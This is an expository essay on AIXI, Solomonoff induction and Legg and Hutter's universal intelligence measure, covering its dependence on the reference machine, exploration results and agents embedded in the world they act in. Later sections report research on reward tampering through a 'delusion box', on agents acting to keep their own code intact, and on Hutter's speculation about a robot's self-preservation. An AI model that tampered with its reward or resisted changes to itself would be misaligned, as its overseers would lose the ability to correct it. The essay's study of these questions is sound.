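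Imagine feeding a universal Turing machine $U$ a program made of coin tosses. The chance of tossing one particular program $p$ is $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so each extra bit halves the chance. The *universal prior* of a string $x$ is the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers programs whose output starts with $x$, whatever follows. Solomonoff's method predicts how likely a continuation is by dividing the prior of $x$ extended by that continuation by the prior of $x$ itself.

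Suppose that only two programs fit 2, 4, 6, 8, a 10-bit program that counts in twos and a 15-bit program for the longer formula. The first has $2^5$, or 32, times the weight of the second, so the method gives 10 a probability of 32/33, about 97%, and 58 the remaining 3%. The method gives longer programs less weight but eliminates a program only when it makes a wrong prediction. If 58 appears next, the shorter program is eliminated and the longer one receives all the weight.

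The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, so the result is a *universal mixture* of every hypothesis that a computer can express. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the mixture learns quickly. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents the result for a sequence of bits from a true source $\mu$ whose probabilities a computer could calculate. At each step, the mixture's error is the gap between its prediction and the true probability. The expected sum of the squared errors, even over an endless sequence, is at most about $0.35\,K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that is about 350 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the error shrinks towards zero as the sequence continues.

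No program can compute the mixture exactly. One reason is that some candidate programs run for an extremely long time before they print anything, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet ever will.

Like the kitten in the basket, Solomonoff's predictor only receives observations, and its predictions don't affect what it receives next. Legg and Hutter objected to tests of intelligence that work this way because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

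### AIXI's choice rule

AIXI acts as well as predicts. Hutter combined Solomonoff's mixture with decision theory, the mathematics of choosing well under uncertainty. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI's two foundations as "otherwise unconnected". Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the choice rule in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

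It is easiest to read from right to left.

1. $q$ is a program for a possible environment, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight, as in Solomonoff's theory.
2. The condition under the last sum keeps only programs that respond to the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$ with exactly the observations and rewards $o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$. Everything before step $k$ has already happened, so a program that gets the past wrong is out. Everything from step $k$ onwards is an imagined future.
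3. $[r_k + \cdots + r_m]$ is the total reward in that future, from the current step $k$ to the last step $m$.
4. Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ adds up the possible percepts at one step, and each $\max_a$ supposes that AIXI will then choose the best action. The two alternate because AIXI sees each percept before it has to act again.
5. $\arg\max$ picks out the action that leads to the highest total, and AIXI takes it.

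For example, suppose AIXI has two steps left and can pull a left or a right lever at each step. Two programs fit its history. In the first, which is 3 bits long, the left lever always gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives nothing. In the second, which is 4 bits long, the rewards are reversed. If AIXI pulls left first, it gets 1 under the first program, pulls left again and gets another 1. Under the second program it gets nothing, switches to the right lever and gets 1. The weighted total is $2 \times \tfrac18 + 1 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac5{16}$. Pulling right first gives $1 \times \tfrac18 + 2 \times \tfrac1{16} = \tfrac4{16}$, so AIXI pulls left. The calculation includes what AIXI will learn from the first pull.

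Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, based partly on a proof that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the 2003 paper, he also said he expected a stronger claim to be true, that no program could learn significantly faster. AIXI is uncomputable because the mixture it uses is uncomputable. A later program, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaced the mixture with a data compressor and the exhaustive planning with sampling. By 2011 it had learned to play noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman without being told the rules.

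### The measure

Legg and Hutter's measure uses the same kind of weights to score any policy $\pi$:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of permitted environments, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. The score is the sum of these expected rewards, each multiplied by its environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, and the total reward in any one environment is at most 1, so the score is also at most 1.

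Suppose there were only three environments, with description lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits.

| Length | Weight | Agent A's reward | A's weighted reward | Agent B's reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.9 | 0.028 |
| **Score** | | | **0.266** | | **0.253** |

B does better in two of the three environments and earns more in total, 2.2 against 1.5. A still gets the higher score because it excels in the simplest environment. The lengths depend on the reference machine, and B could score higher with a different one. The full measure also gives simple environments more weight. Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, yet an agent's score is almost completely determined by its results in those with a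 complexity of 100 or less.

Legg and Hutter checked that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores very low. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, because it can only play chess. An agent that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher than both, and one that also looks two steps ahead scores higher still. AIXI has the highest possible score. But Legg and Hutter derived the measure from a ranking that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's own equations, so AIXI's score isn't independent evidence that it is intelligent.

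They were less sure whether a person would score much higher than some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling signals from human senses. Most of the environments in the sum would look to a person like streams of arbitrary symbols. A person's body would therefore lower their score, even though the definition ignores the body.

### What the record leaves out

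Hutter's 2003 paper models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has its own working tape, and the two working tapes are "mutually inaccessible". Most of what the theory omits follows from this arrangement and from the definition of a policy.

| What is missing | Where it disappears |
|---|---|
| The computer | A policy can be any function from histories to the odds of each action, including one that no computer could calculate. |
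| Speed | The step number counts turns, not seconds, and the environment waits for every action. |
| Memory | The policy receives the whole history as its input, so the agent never has to store it and can't forget any of it. |
| Damage | The environment affects the agent only by sending percepts. It can't write on the agent's private tape or alter its policy. |
| Death | A policy has an action for every history, and the measure adds up rewards forever. AIXI does have a last step, $m$, but no action can bring it closer. |

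Ignoring the time an agent takes to act matters most for AIXI. Marcus Hutter said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020 that AIXI is optimal in the reward it collects per turn but takes infinite time to produce one action, while "the world continues whether you want it or not".

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player can die. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to them one at a time and asks "Yes or No?" Each "Yes" wins the note and each "No" loses it. An intelligent player soon says "Yes" every time, but the questioner shoots anyone who says "Yes" in the thirteenth round. Legg and Hutter use the story to show that the intelligent choice isn't always the successful one. As with the crushed chip, their notation records the death only as rewards of 0 from then on, which are the same rewards the player would have received if the questioner had left with the remaining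 notes instead of shooting.

### The case for leaving it out

Legg and Hutter defended these omissions. Some of the definitions they collected require efficient use of time or computing power, a requirement Legg and Hutter call "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computing are unavoidable, every real agent's performance already reflects them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. People also don't normally judge intelligence by the resources behind it. A rat that learned and solved problems as well as a human wouldn't count as more intelligent than the human because its brain was smaller.

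The "superfluous" half of the argument works for memory, since a machine that forgets follows a forgetful policy and scores lower. It works less well for speed, because the same program can follow the same policy on a slow computer and a fast one. A theorist could fix this by making each step last a tenth of a second and counting "no answer yet" as an action, so that the slow machine follows a worse policy. But then the score would measure the program and the computer together, which is part of what the embodied critics want.

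A second reason is to avoid human bias. Legg and Hutter object that the Turing test measures how human a machine seems. In one contest, a judge took a person for a machine because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". They also observe that if survival or number of offspring were the standard, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. They preferred to build on computation because every general model of it proposed so far has the same power, which suggests that the concept isn't the product of one culture or species. They admit that the choice of reference machine brings back some bias.

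The third reason is that idealisation gives the theory a clear upper limit. Hutter compares AIXI to the theory of perfect play in chess, which no computer can carry out but which defines what programmers' shortcuts approximate. Samuel Alexander defends the infinite lifetimes by comparing them to Turing machines, which have endless tapes and run forever. Alexander argues that computer science would be worse off if its theorems depended on guesses about the end of the universe. Alexander also imagines a chess champion trapped on the sinking Titanic, who will almost certainly never play again. Alexander still counts the champion's skill as part of their intelligence, but concedes that the answer could go either way.

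These are good arguments for having such a measure but weaker arguments for stopping there, and Hutter doesn't quite claim otherwise. In the 2020 interview he said that a notion of intelligence that included computing limits would be even more useful, but that nobody had yet found a satisfactory one.

### The body as part of the environment

A dualist's best reply to the embodied critics is that the theory already includes sensors and limbs, as part of the environment rather than the agent.

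Suppose a small robot is in a room with a lamp. Its program receives "left" or "right", depending on where the light is brighter, and sends command 1 for left and command 2 for right. In the first body, command 1 steers left and command 2 steers right, so the robot reaches the lamp and gets a reward of 1. In the second body, the wires to the wheels are crossed, so the same program steers the robot away from the lamp and it gets no reward.

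This doesn't prove that a policy alone can't be intelligent. The policy interacts with the room only through a particular set of wires, and the same commands produce different responses through each set. Legg and Hutter would therefore count the room with each set of wires as a separate environment, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. A computer could simulate both, so both are already in the sum. Their complexities are close, because adding an instruction to swap the commands turns a program for $\mu_1$ into a program for $\mu_2$.

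If the weights are 1/8 and 1/16, the robot's fixed policy collects $\tfrac18 \times 1 + \tfrac1{16} \times 0 = 0.125$ from the pair. A more careful policy tries command 1, checks which way the light moves and swaps the commands if necessary. The test takes a little time, so this policy earns 0.9 with either body and collects $0.9 \times \left(\tfrac18 + \tfrac1{16}\right) \approx 0.169$ from the pair. The measure therefore rewards a policy for adapting to whichever body it has.

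The reply also covers McGeer's walker, whose good legs make its environment easy. A critic can still object that this divides an animal strangely, because nerves outside the brain also process signals and the commands may not begin in any single place. The dividing line is therefore arbitrary, but that doesn't make the calculation wrong.

The reply fails for the computer that runs the policy. A theorist can count the camera, wheels and wires as part of the environment because the policy remains as the agent. If the computer is also counted as part of the environment, nothing physical remains of the agent, so the theory has no agent that could break.

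### Answers to critics

The 2007 paper replies to eight common criticisms, none of which is about the body. The first is that the definition is obviously false, and the second is that it is obviously true and everybody already knew it.

Legg and Hutter answer Searle's Chinese Room argument by saying that if understanding affects performance, their measure already captures it, because the measure covers performance in every well-defined situation. If understanding has no effect on performance, they consider it irrelevant to their aim of building powerful machines. They say the same about consciousness, emotion and free will. This answer won't satisfy anyone who counts understanding as part of intelligence regardless of its effect on performance.

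Other critics cited the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that their measure, unlike the theorem, doesn't give every problem equal weight. They answer the objection that the universe might not be computable by arguing that all known laws of physics are computable, including those of quantum theory.

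The criticism most relevant to the body is that reward may belong to the agent rather than the environment, which supplies it in Legg and Hutter's framework. The universe has no built-in reward signal, and when a person touches something hot, the pain arises inside the person. Legg and Hutter accept that this is a problem, but they can't simply give the agent control of its rewards, since a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, much as a person might take drugs. They concede that "a more accurate framework" would have three parts: an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the state of the environment and issues rewards. For simplicity they include the goal system in the environment, so the framework treats a person's capacity for pain, like their limbs, as external to the agent.

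### What Hutter has said about bodies since

In 2012 Hutter imagined putting an AIXI "brain" into a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO. Its observations would come from cameras and microphones, and its actions would control a loudspeaker and the motors in its limbs. Its reward would combine marks from teachers with its own "well-being", such as its battery level and the condition of its body parts, so the robot would look after its body. It would begin with almost no knowledge of the world and would have to learn to see, speak and move. Hutter thought that without a teacher it "would simply run out of battery".

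Hutter also guessed at how the robot would treat its own survival. He thought it probably wouldn't take drugs, meaning tamper with its reward system, because that could kill it and so lower its long-term reward. But he thought it might well commit suicide if its upbringing had led it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards. He left open whether an agent could learn self-preservation or would need some of it built in.

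Hutter answered yes and no when asked on the Lex Fridman Podcast whether general intelligence needs a body. He thought that a physical robot was unnecessary and probably a distraction, and that insisting on one was "confusing the body with the mind". But in his view, experience in a simulated three-dimensional world might help an agent that had to talk with people about objects and space, though it might even harm one meant only to prove theorems.

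Hutter was more worried about mistakes that an agent can't undo. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always recover. He pointed out that one second of inattention at the wheel can leave a driver paralysed for life, and said that researchers had developed very little theory for such cases.

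## How the measure depends on the computer chosen to describe environments, 2008 to 2015

Legg and Hutter's scores depend on how many bits the reference machine needs to describe each environment. In the three-environment example it needed 2, 3 and 5, and agent A beat agent B by 0.266 to 0.253. Suppose another universal machine needs 3 bits for the first environment and 2 for the second. Both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards:

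| Old length | New length | New weight | A's weighted reward | B's weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.016 | 0.028 |
| **Score** | | | **0.141** | **0.291** |

B now scores about twice as high as A, although neither the agents nor the computers they run on have changed. By 2015 it was clear that the choice of reference machine could give almost any agent a score near the top or bottom of the scale.

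### Why prediction survives a bad choice

A bad reference machine does only limited harm to a system that just predicts. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) gives an extreme example of such a machine, which prints the recorded results of a million coin tosses whenever its program is "0". If a program starts with 1, the machine ignores the 1 and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. This rigged machine gives the string of tosses a probability of more than 1/2, while the ordinary machine almost certainly gives it about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$.

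Someone who used Solomonoff's method with the rigged machine would begin by expecting those million tosses. But when the real sequence first differed from them, the method would eliminate the program "0". Every other program is one bit longer than it was, so their relative weights are unchanged, and the rigging causes roughly one mistake. More generally, the limit on a predictor's total errors depends on the complexity of the sequence, and changing the machine changes that complexity, and therefore the limit, by no more than a constant.

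The constant can be large. In 1965 Andrei Kolmogorov guessed that complexities measured on different reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, which hardly matters for a text as long as *War and Peace*. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025), in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, compare the constant to the length of an interpreter for one programming language written in another, which suggests 10,000 to 100,000 bits. Even a constant this large matters little for prediction if the sequence is long enough. It affects an intelligence score more because description length is in the exponent of each environment's weight, so an extra 100 bits divides the weight by $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$.

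Unlike a predictor, which sees the next symbol whatever it guesses, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its prior wrongly makes an action look disastrous, the agent may never try that action and so never discover the error.

### Rigging the test

Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) shows how to make the measure favour any chosen environment. The construction starts with an ordinary machine, an environment $\mu$ and a whole number $n$, and defines a new machine. On the new machine, the program "1" produces $\mu$. Programs that start with between 1 and $n$ zeros followed by a 1 produce nothing. If a program starts with $n+1$ zeros, the new machine runs the rest of it as the ordinary machine would.

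The chosen environment now has a one-bit description and a weight of 1/2. All the others have a combined weight of at most $2^{-n}$, which is less than a thousandth if $n$ is 10. An agent's score is therefore half its reward in $\mu$, to within a thousandth. If $\mu$ is a game of chess, Deep Blue does very well on the measure of universal intelligence, because the measure is in effect a chess test.

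Hibbard proved that giving every environment the same weight can make the measure useless. His proof concerns environments with a finite number of states that never return to a state they have left. He argued that the physical universe is like this, since some irreversible process is always under way somewhere. For every such environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is another that is identical except that it gives 0. The agent can't tell them apart until it has acted, and then it can't return to that state to use what it learned. If all environments with the same number of states count equally, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, that score is 0.5.

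A useful measure has to favour some environments over others, and somebody has to decide which. Hibbard doubted that the environments with the shortest programs should count most. Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short programs in Solomonoff's theory, where the programs are answers, but in the intelligence measure they are more like exam questions, and longer questions tend to be harder. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor.

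Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with upper and lower limits on their length. They would use numerical variables, so that similar actions would usually have similar results, as they do in the physical world. His proposal would prevent a single one-bit environment from dominating the score, but someone would still have to choose the language and the limits.

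### The dogmatic prior

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that the choice of machine could also make AIXI itself perform badly. They discounted future rewards and scaled the total so that the value of any course of action lay between 0 and 1.

Their first example, the *indifference prior*, is for an AIXI that has two possible actions and counts reward from only its first $m$ steps. Every program on the rigged machine begins with $m$ extra bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions at each step whose bit is 1. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so neither action has a higher expected reward, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter admit that this machine is unnatural, since it has no working programs of $m$ bits or fewer, and that an AIXI that counted reward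 from more steps would avoid the problem.

The *dogmatic prior* is more damaging. The proof works for any small number $\varepsilon$, and here $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

1. Pick any policy $\pi$ that a computer could follow, such as "always pull the left lever".
2. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments. Define a punishing environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ for as long as the agent obeys $\pi$. After the first disobedient action, $\nu$ pays 0 forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
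3. Combine the two into a new mixture, $\xi' = \tfrac12\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\xi$, so that $\nu$ has a weight of 0.5 and $\xi$ a weight of 0.05. Every environment in $\xi$ keeps some weight, so $\xi'$ is still universal. (The weights of a universal prior may add up to less than 1.)
4. Suppose the agent has obeyed so far. Both $\nu$ and $\xi$ gave the same probability to everything it has seen, so its experience is no evidence for or against $\nu$. The posterior weight of $\nu$ is $0.5/0.55 = 1/1.1$, or about 0.909, however long the agent has been obeying.
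5. Disobeying is worth nothing if $\nu$ is true and at most 1 otherwise. Its expected value is at most $0.1/1.1$, or about 0.091.
6. Obeying is worth the same under $\nu$ as under $\xi$. If that value is more than 0.1, obeying is better.

AIXI therefore obeys, learns nothing about $\nu$ by doing so, and faces the same calculation at the next step.

Suppose the left lever gives an average reward of 0.2 and the right lever gives 0.9. AIXI learns the left lever's value accurately but keeps pulling it forever, so it never gets the single reward from the right lever that would refute $\nu$. With a smaller $\varepsilon$, it would keep pulling an even worse lever. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that predicts only a third of the bits correctly, while random guessing would get half.

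The trick works on other agents that weigh hypotheses as AIXI does, but it needs an environment in which punishment can last forever. An agent's behaviour does approach the best possible if its hypotheses include only simple, fully observable environments where it can always recover from a mistake, and if it looks further ahead as time passes. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds another bad prior, which stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from taking any action at all.

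### What happened to AIXI's optimality

Whichever machine defines the measure, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it has a dogmatic prior for a computable policy that scores terribly, because it will copy that policy closely. Leike and Hutter also kept AIXI as it was and changed the measure instead. They gave nearly all the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to rewards of 0 forever and any other first action leads to rewards of 1 forever. With 99% of the weight there, AIXI scores at most 0.01, and an agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99.

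Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of machine. If the measure uses the dogmatic prior for doing nothing, even the best agent almost always does nothing.

AIXI still scores highest, by definition, when the measure uses the same machine as AIXI to describe environments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the measure's upper bound in this sense.

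Hutter's case for AIXI also rested on the proof that it is *Pareto optimal*, meaning no other agent at least matches it in every environment and beats it in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that in the class of all computable environments, *every* policy is Pareto optimal. If a rival beats policy $\pi$ in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Another computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever to an agent that acts as $\pi$ does and 0 forever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it doesn't match $\pi$ in every environment. In the coin game, a player who always guesses 0 heads is Pareto optimal, because one of these environments rewards only that guess.

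This result is a more serious problem for the measure when combined with Hibbard's. If two deterministic policies ever act differently after the same history, one environment favours the first policy and another favours the second. Hibbard's construction can give either environment half the total weight, so someone can build a reference machine that ranks whichever policy they prefer first, and the reversal of A and B did not depend on the particular numbers in the example.

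In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "completely and essentially uniquely defined", but the 2015 paper, which he co-authored, calls it a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

### The search for a natural machine

One obvious reply is that nobody would choose such an unnatural machine. Müller tried to make this precise by proposing that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. The machine with a million coin tosses built in needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, which needs about a million extra bits to imitate it. Müller considered a process in which machines repeatedly imitate one another at random. If the process settled down, the share of time it spent at each machine would measure how natural that machine was.

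Müller proved that the process doesn't settle down when all machines are included. It can move along an endless chain of machines, each of which mostly imitates slightly altered copies of itself, much like a computer virus. Müller also argued that no other method could remove the ambiguity completely. A physicist describing a box of gas can list the particles' positions or their velocities first, and can write the numbers in various formats. These descriptions may differ in complexity, and there is no mathematical reason to call any one of them the right one.

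Researchers have proposed particular machines anyway. Leonid Levin designed one in the 1970s in the hope of keeping the constants down to tens or hundreds of bits, and Gregory Chaitin built another from the programming language LISP. As far as Bauwens and colleagues can tell, nobody else has made essential use of either. John Tromp's version, which uses a minimal system called combinatory logic, has a universal program of only 425 bits. It is hard to see why this elegance should decide which of two agents is more intelligent.

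Another option is to accept only machines that can imitate, and be imitated by, some familiar machine using a few extra bits. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the familiar machine. By their own figures, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the dogmatic machine needs at most 4 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. The number needed in the other direction depends partly on the length of the policy, and "do nothing" is a very short policy. A limit on extra bits would therefore exclude a machine with a million built-in coin tosses, but it might well allow one with a simple dogma.

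### Making the agent explore

The other main repair is to change the agent so that it sometimes tries actions that look bad. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's behaviour would approach the best possible in every computable environment, at least on average over time, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, called an agent *weakly* asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall shrinks to zero, and *strongly* asymptotically optimal if the shortfall itself does. They proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, for any reasonable way of discounting the future.

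Agents that act partly at random can do better. In *Thompson sampling*, the agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. Under the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in eleven would be an environment other than $\nu$. Eventually such a pick would lead the agent to pull the right lever, and the reward would refute $\nu$. Leike and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, proved that this agent reaches the weak goal in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends the method as a remedy for bad priors.

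Three years later, *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced Inq, an agent that reaches the strong goal. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Its chance of exploring shrinks toward zero, but it never stops exploring altogether. The result requires that the agent not keep becoming more farsighted, but it holds for any prior that gives every environment some weight, so it doesn't depend on the reference machine.

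The newest result comes from Kim and Lee (2026). *A Model-Free Universal AI* describes AIQI, an agent that doesn't model its environment. It predicts directly how much reward will follow each action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally acts at random. Kim and Lee proved that its shortfall eventually stays within any margin chosen in advance, however small. Deterministic policies, including AIXI, can't guarantee this for margins below 1/4. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 5% and the margin is 0.1, the proof allows random action on at most one step in 2,000. The proof also assumes that the agent's candidate predictions include the correct one. This assumption is delicate because the correct prediction depends on what the agent itself will do. By adding random exploration, Kim and Lee also repaired a faulty proof about Self-AIXI, a variant that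 predicts its own behaviour.

These results help defend the agent, but they don't solve the problem with the measure. They describe behaviour in the limit, so an agent could act foolishly for a million years and still meet their criteria. They also don't determine whether A or B is more intelligent.

Exploration can also be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a result about environments that never offer an endless run of near-perfect rewards. In these environments, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, eventually either cause any given event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. It still counts as optimal, because the definition compares it only with the best that any policy could do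 from that point on. The warehouse machine would meet this standard after being crushed by the crate, since no policy could then do better.

This makes the dogmatic AIXI look a little less foolish. A universal agent is supposed to take the possibility of the punishing environment $\nu$ seriously, and in a warehouse some commands do bring down crates. An agent can't find out which threats are real without testing them. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and in the limit does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than optimality, but more sensible for a machine that could break.

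### What the result means for bodies

If no reference machine is the natural choice and exploration doesn't fix the measure, then a score is relative to the machine chosen. "B is more intelligent than A" is incomplete until someone names the reference machine, just as "the train is moving at 50 miles an hour" is incomplete until someone says relative to what. A relative measure can still be useful, but it can't be the neutral standard that Legg and Hutter wanted for all possible minds.

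The proof concerns the prior, so it does not show that the measure failed because it left out the body. With the dogmatic prior, a warehouse machine whose program runs on its own arm will follow the prescribed policy as rigidly as one whose program runs in another country. A theorist who counted the whole robot as the agent would still have to decide how much weight to give each environment. To argue for embodiment from this result, a critic needs a further premise that connects the reference machine to physical hardware. Michael Timothy Bennett later supplied one in arguing against software minds.

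## Agents that are part of the world they act in, 2011 to 2019

Giving AIXI a better prior or making it explore still leaves it outside its environment, where nothing can damage it. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) put the agent inside the environment. They compared the usual framework to dualism in the philosophy of mind and their own to physicalism, because in theirs the environment stores the agent's program, runs it and can change it. They started with Legg's measure of intelligence and removed the assumptions that separate the agent from its environment one at a time.

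Legg's measure, written one step at a time, gives a policy $\pi$ the following value after a history $h$:

$$V(\pi, h) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid h) \sum_{o} \xi(o \mid ha)\,\big[\,r + V(\pi, hao)\,\big]$$

Here $\xi$ is a universal mixture of environments, $r$ is the reward that comes with the observation $o$, and the $V$ on the right is the value of everything that happens later. The same $\pi$ appears on both sides, so the agent keeps the same policy whatever it does and whatever happens to it.

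### Computing against the clock

That policy also acts at once, however much computing it needs. Stuart Russell had removed this privilege before AIXI existed. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, considered chess under tournament rules on a personal computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end will choose the right move, but it may take $10^{50}$ times too long, and by then it has lost on time. No program can play perfect chess under these conditions, so they asked for the best program that a given machine can run:

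$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

The machine $M$ can run any program in the set $\mathcal{L}_M$, and $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected score of program $l$ on $M$ across a set of environments $\mathbf{E}$. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program in $\mathcal{L}_M$ has a higher expected score. The machine runs its program for a fixed amount of time at each step. If the program hasn't produced an action by then, the machine may do nothing while the environment continues to change. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must be the best at chess, though nobody knows which.

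One of their examples compares three procedures for choosing an action when a deadline may arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. An automated mail sorter has this kind of problem, because it must choose a bin before the next letter arrives. A procedure earns its quality score if it finishes before the deadline and nothing otherwise. The last column shows the results on a computer twice as fast.

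| Procedure | Quality | Running time | Expected score | Expected score at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.2 | 2 seconds | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 seconds | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Careful | 0.7 | 7 seconds | 0.21 | 0.455 |

The medium procedure is best on the slower computer, and the careful one is best on the faster computer. Bounded optimality therefore has one feature of an embodied definition, because a program can be scored only on a specified machine. But the machine matters only for its speed and memory, and a letter that jams the sorter can't damage the chip running the program.

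Orseau and Ring combined this standard with Legg's measure and let the program rewrite itself. At each step, the program has a fixed amount of time and memory to produce both an action and the next version of its own code, which nothing else can change.

### Code that the environment can rewrite

In the next stage, the environment can touch it. The agent's current program, $\pi_t$, sends out an action and a proposal for its own next version. The environment returns an observation and the actual next version, $\pi_{t+1}$, which may not match the proposal. If $a$ now stands for the action and proposal together, and $o$ for the observation and the new code together, the value becomes

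$$V(\pi_t, h) = \sum_{a} \pi_t(a) \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\, u(hao) + V(\pi_{t+1}, hao)\big]$$

The environment's probabilities are now $\rho$. A utility function $u$, which scores each history between 0 and 1, replaces the reward, and the weights $\gamma_t$ determine how much each step counts. The most important change is that $\pi_{t+1}$ replaces $\pi$ at the end of the line. The next action comes from whatever the environment has left in place, whether that is the same program, an upgrade or a crushed chip.

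Orseau and Ring no longer need separate channels for actions and observations, so they drop the symbols for both, and the history becomes an alternating list of actual and proposed agents. The environment writes the whole of $\pi_{t+1}$, so it can write an observation into it, much as a camera changes some of the bits in a robot's memory. It can also read the whole proposal, so an action can be some bits in the proposal that a motor responds to. For the robot in the room with a lamp, "light on the left" and "steer left" both become changes to a stretch of memory that the robot shares with the room.

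In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau had already studied how such agents would behave. They imagined a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its own inputs. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself a reward of 1 at every step. If it earned 0.6 on average without the box, it would switch by the time it was about 71% sure that the box existed. After that, it could gain nothing more and could lose only its code. In a simplified case, they argued, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its program intact. An agent outside its environment could use the box without risking its code.

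An environment that contains the agent's code can also give the agent low rewards because of that code. Orseau and Ring point out that for every agent there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent can do at least as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. Exploring doesn't help, because the reward depends only on the agent's code, whatever actions it takes. A warehouse whose owner unplugs every machine of a certain make would be such an environment.

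Two machines with the same policy but different code can earn different rewards, so a policy alone no longer determines a score. The result is less damaging to the idea of measuring intelligence, because a measure needs only a best weighted average across environments, and an environment that penalizes one particular program may warrant very little weight.

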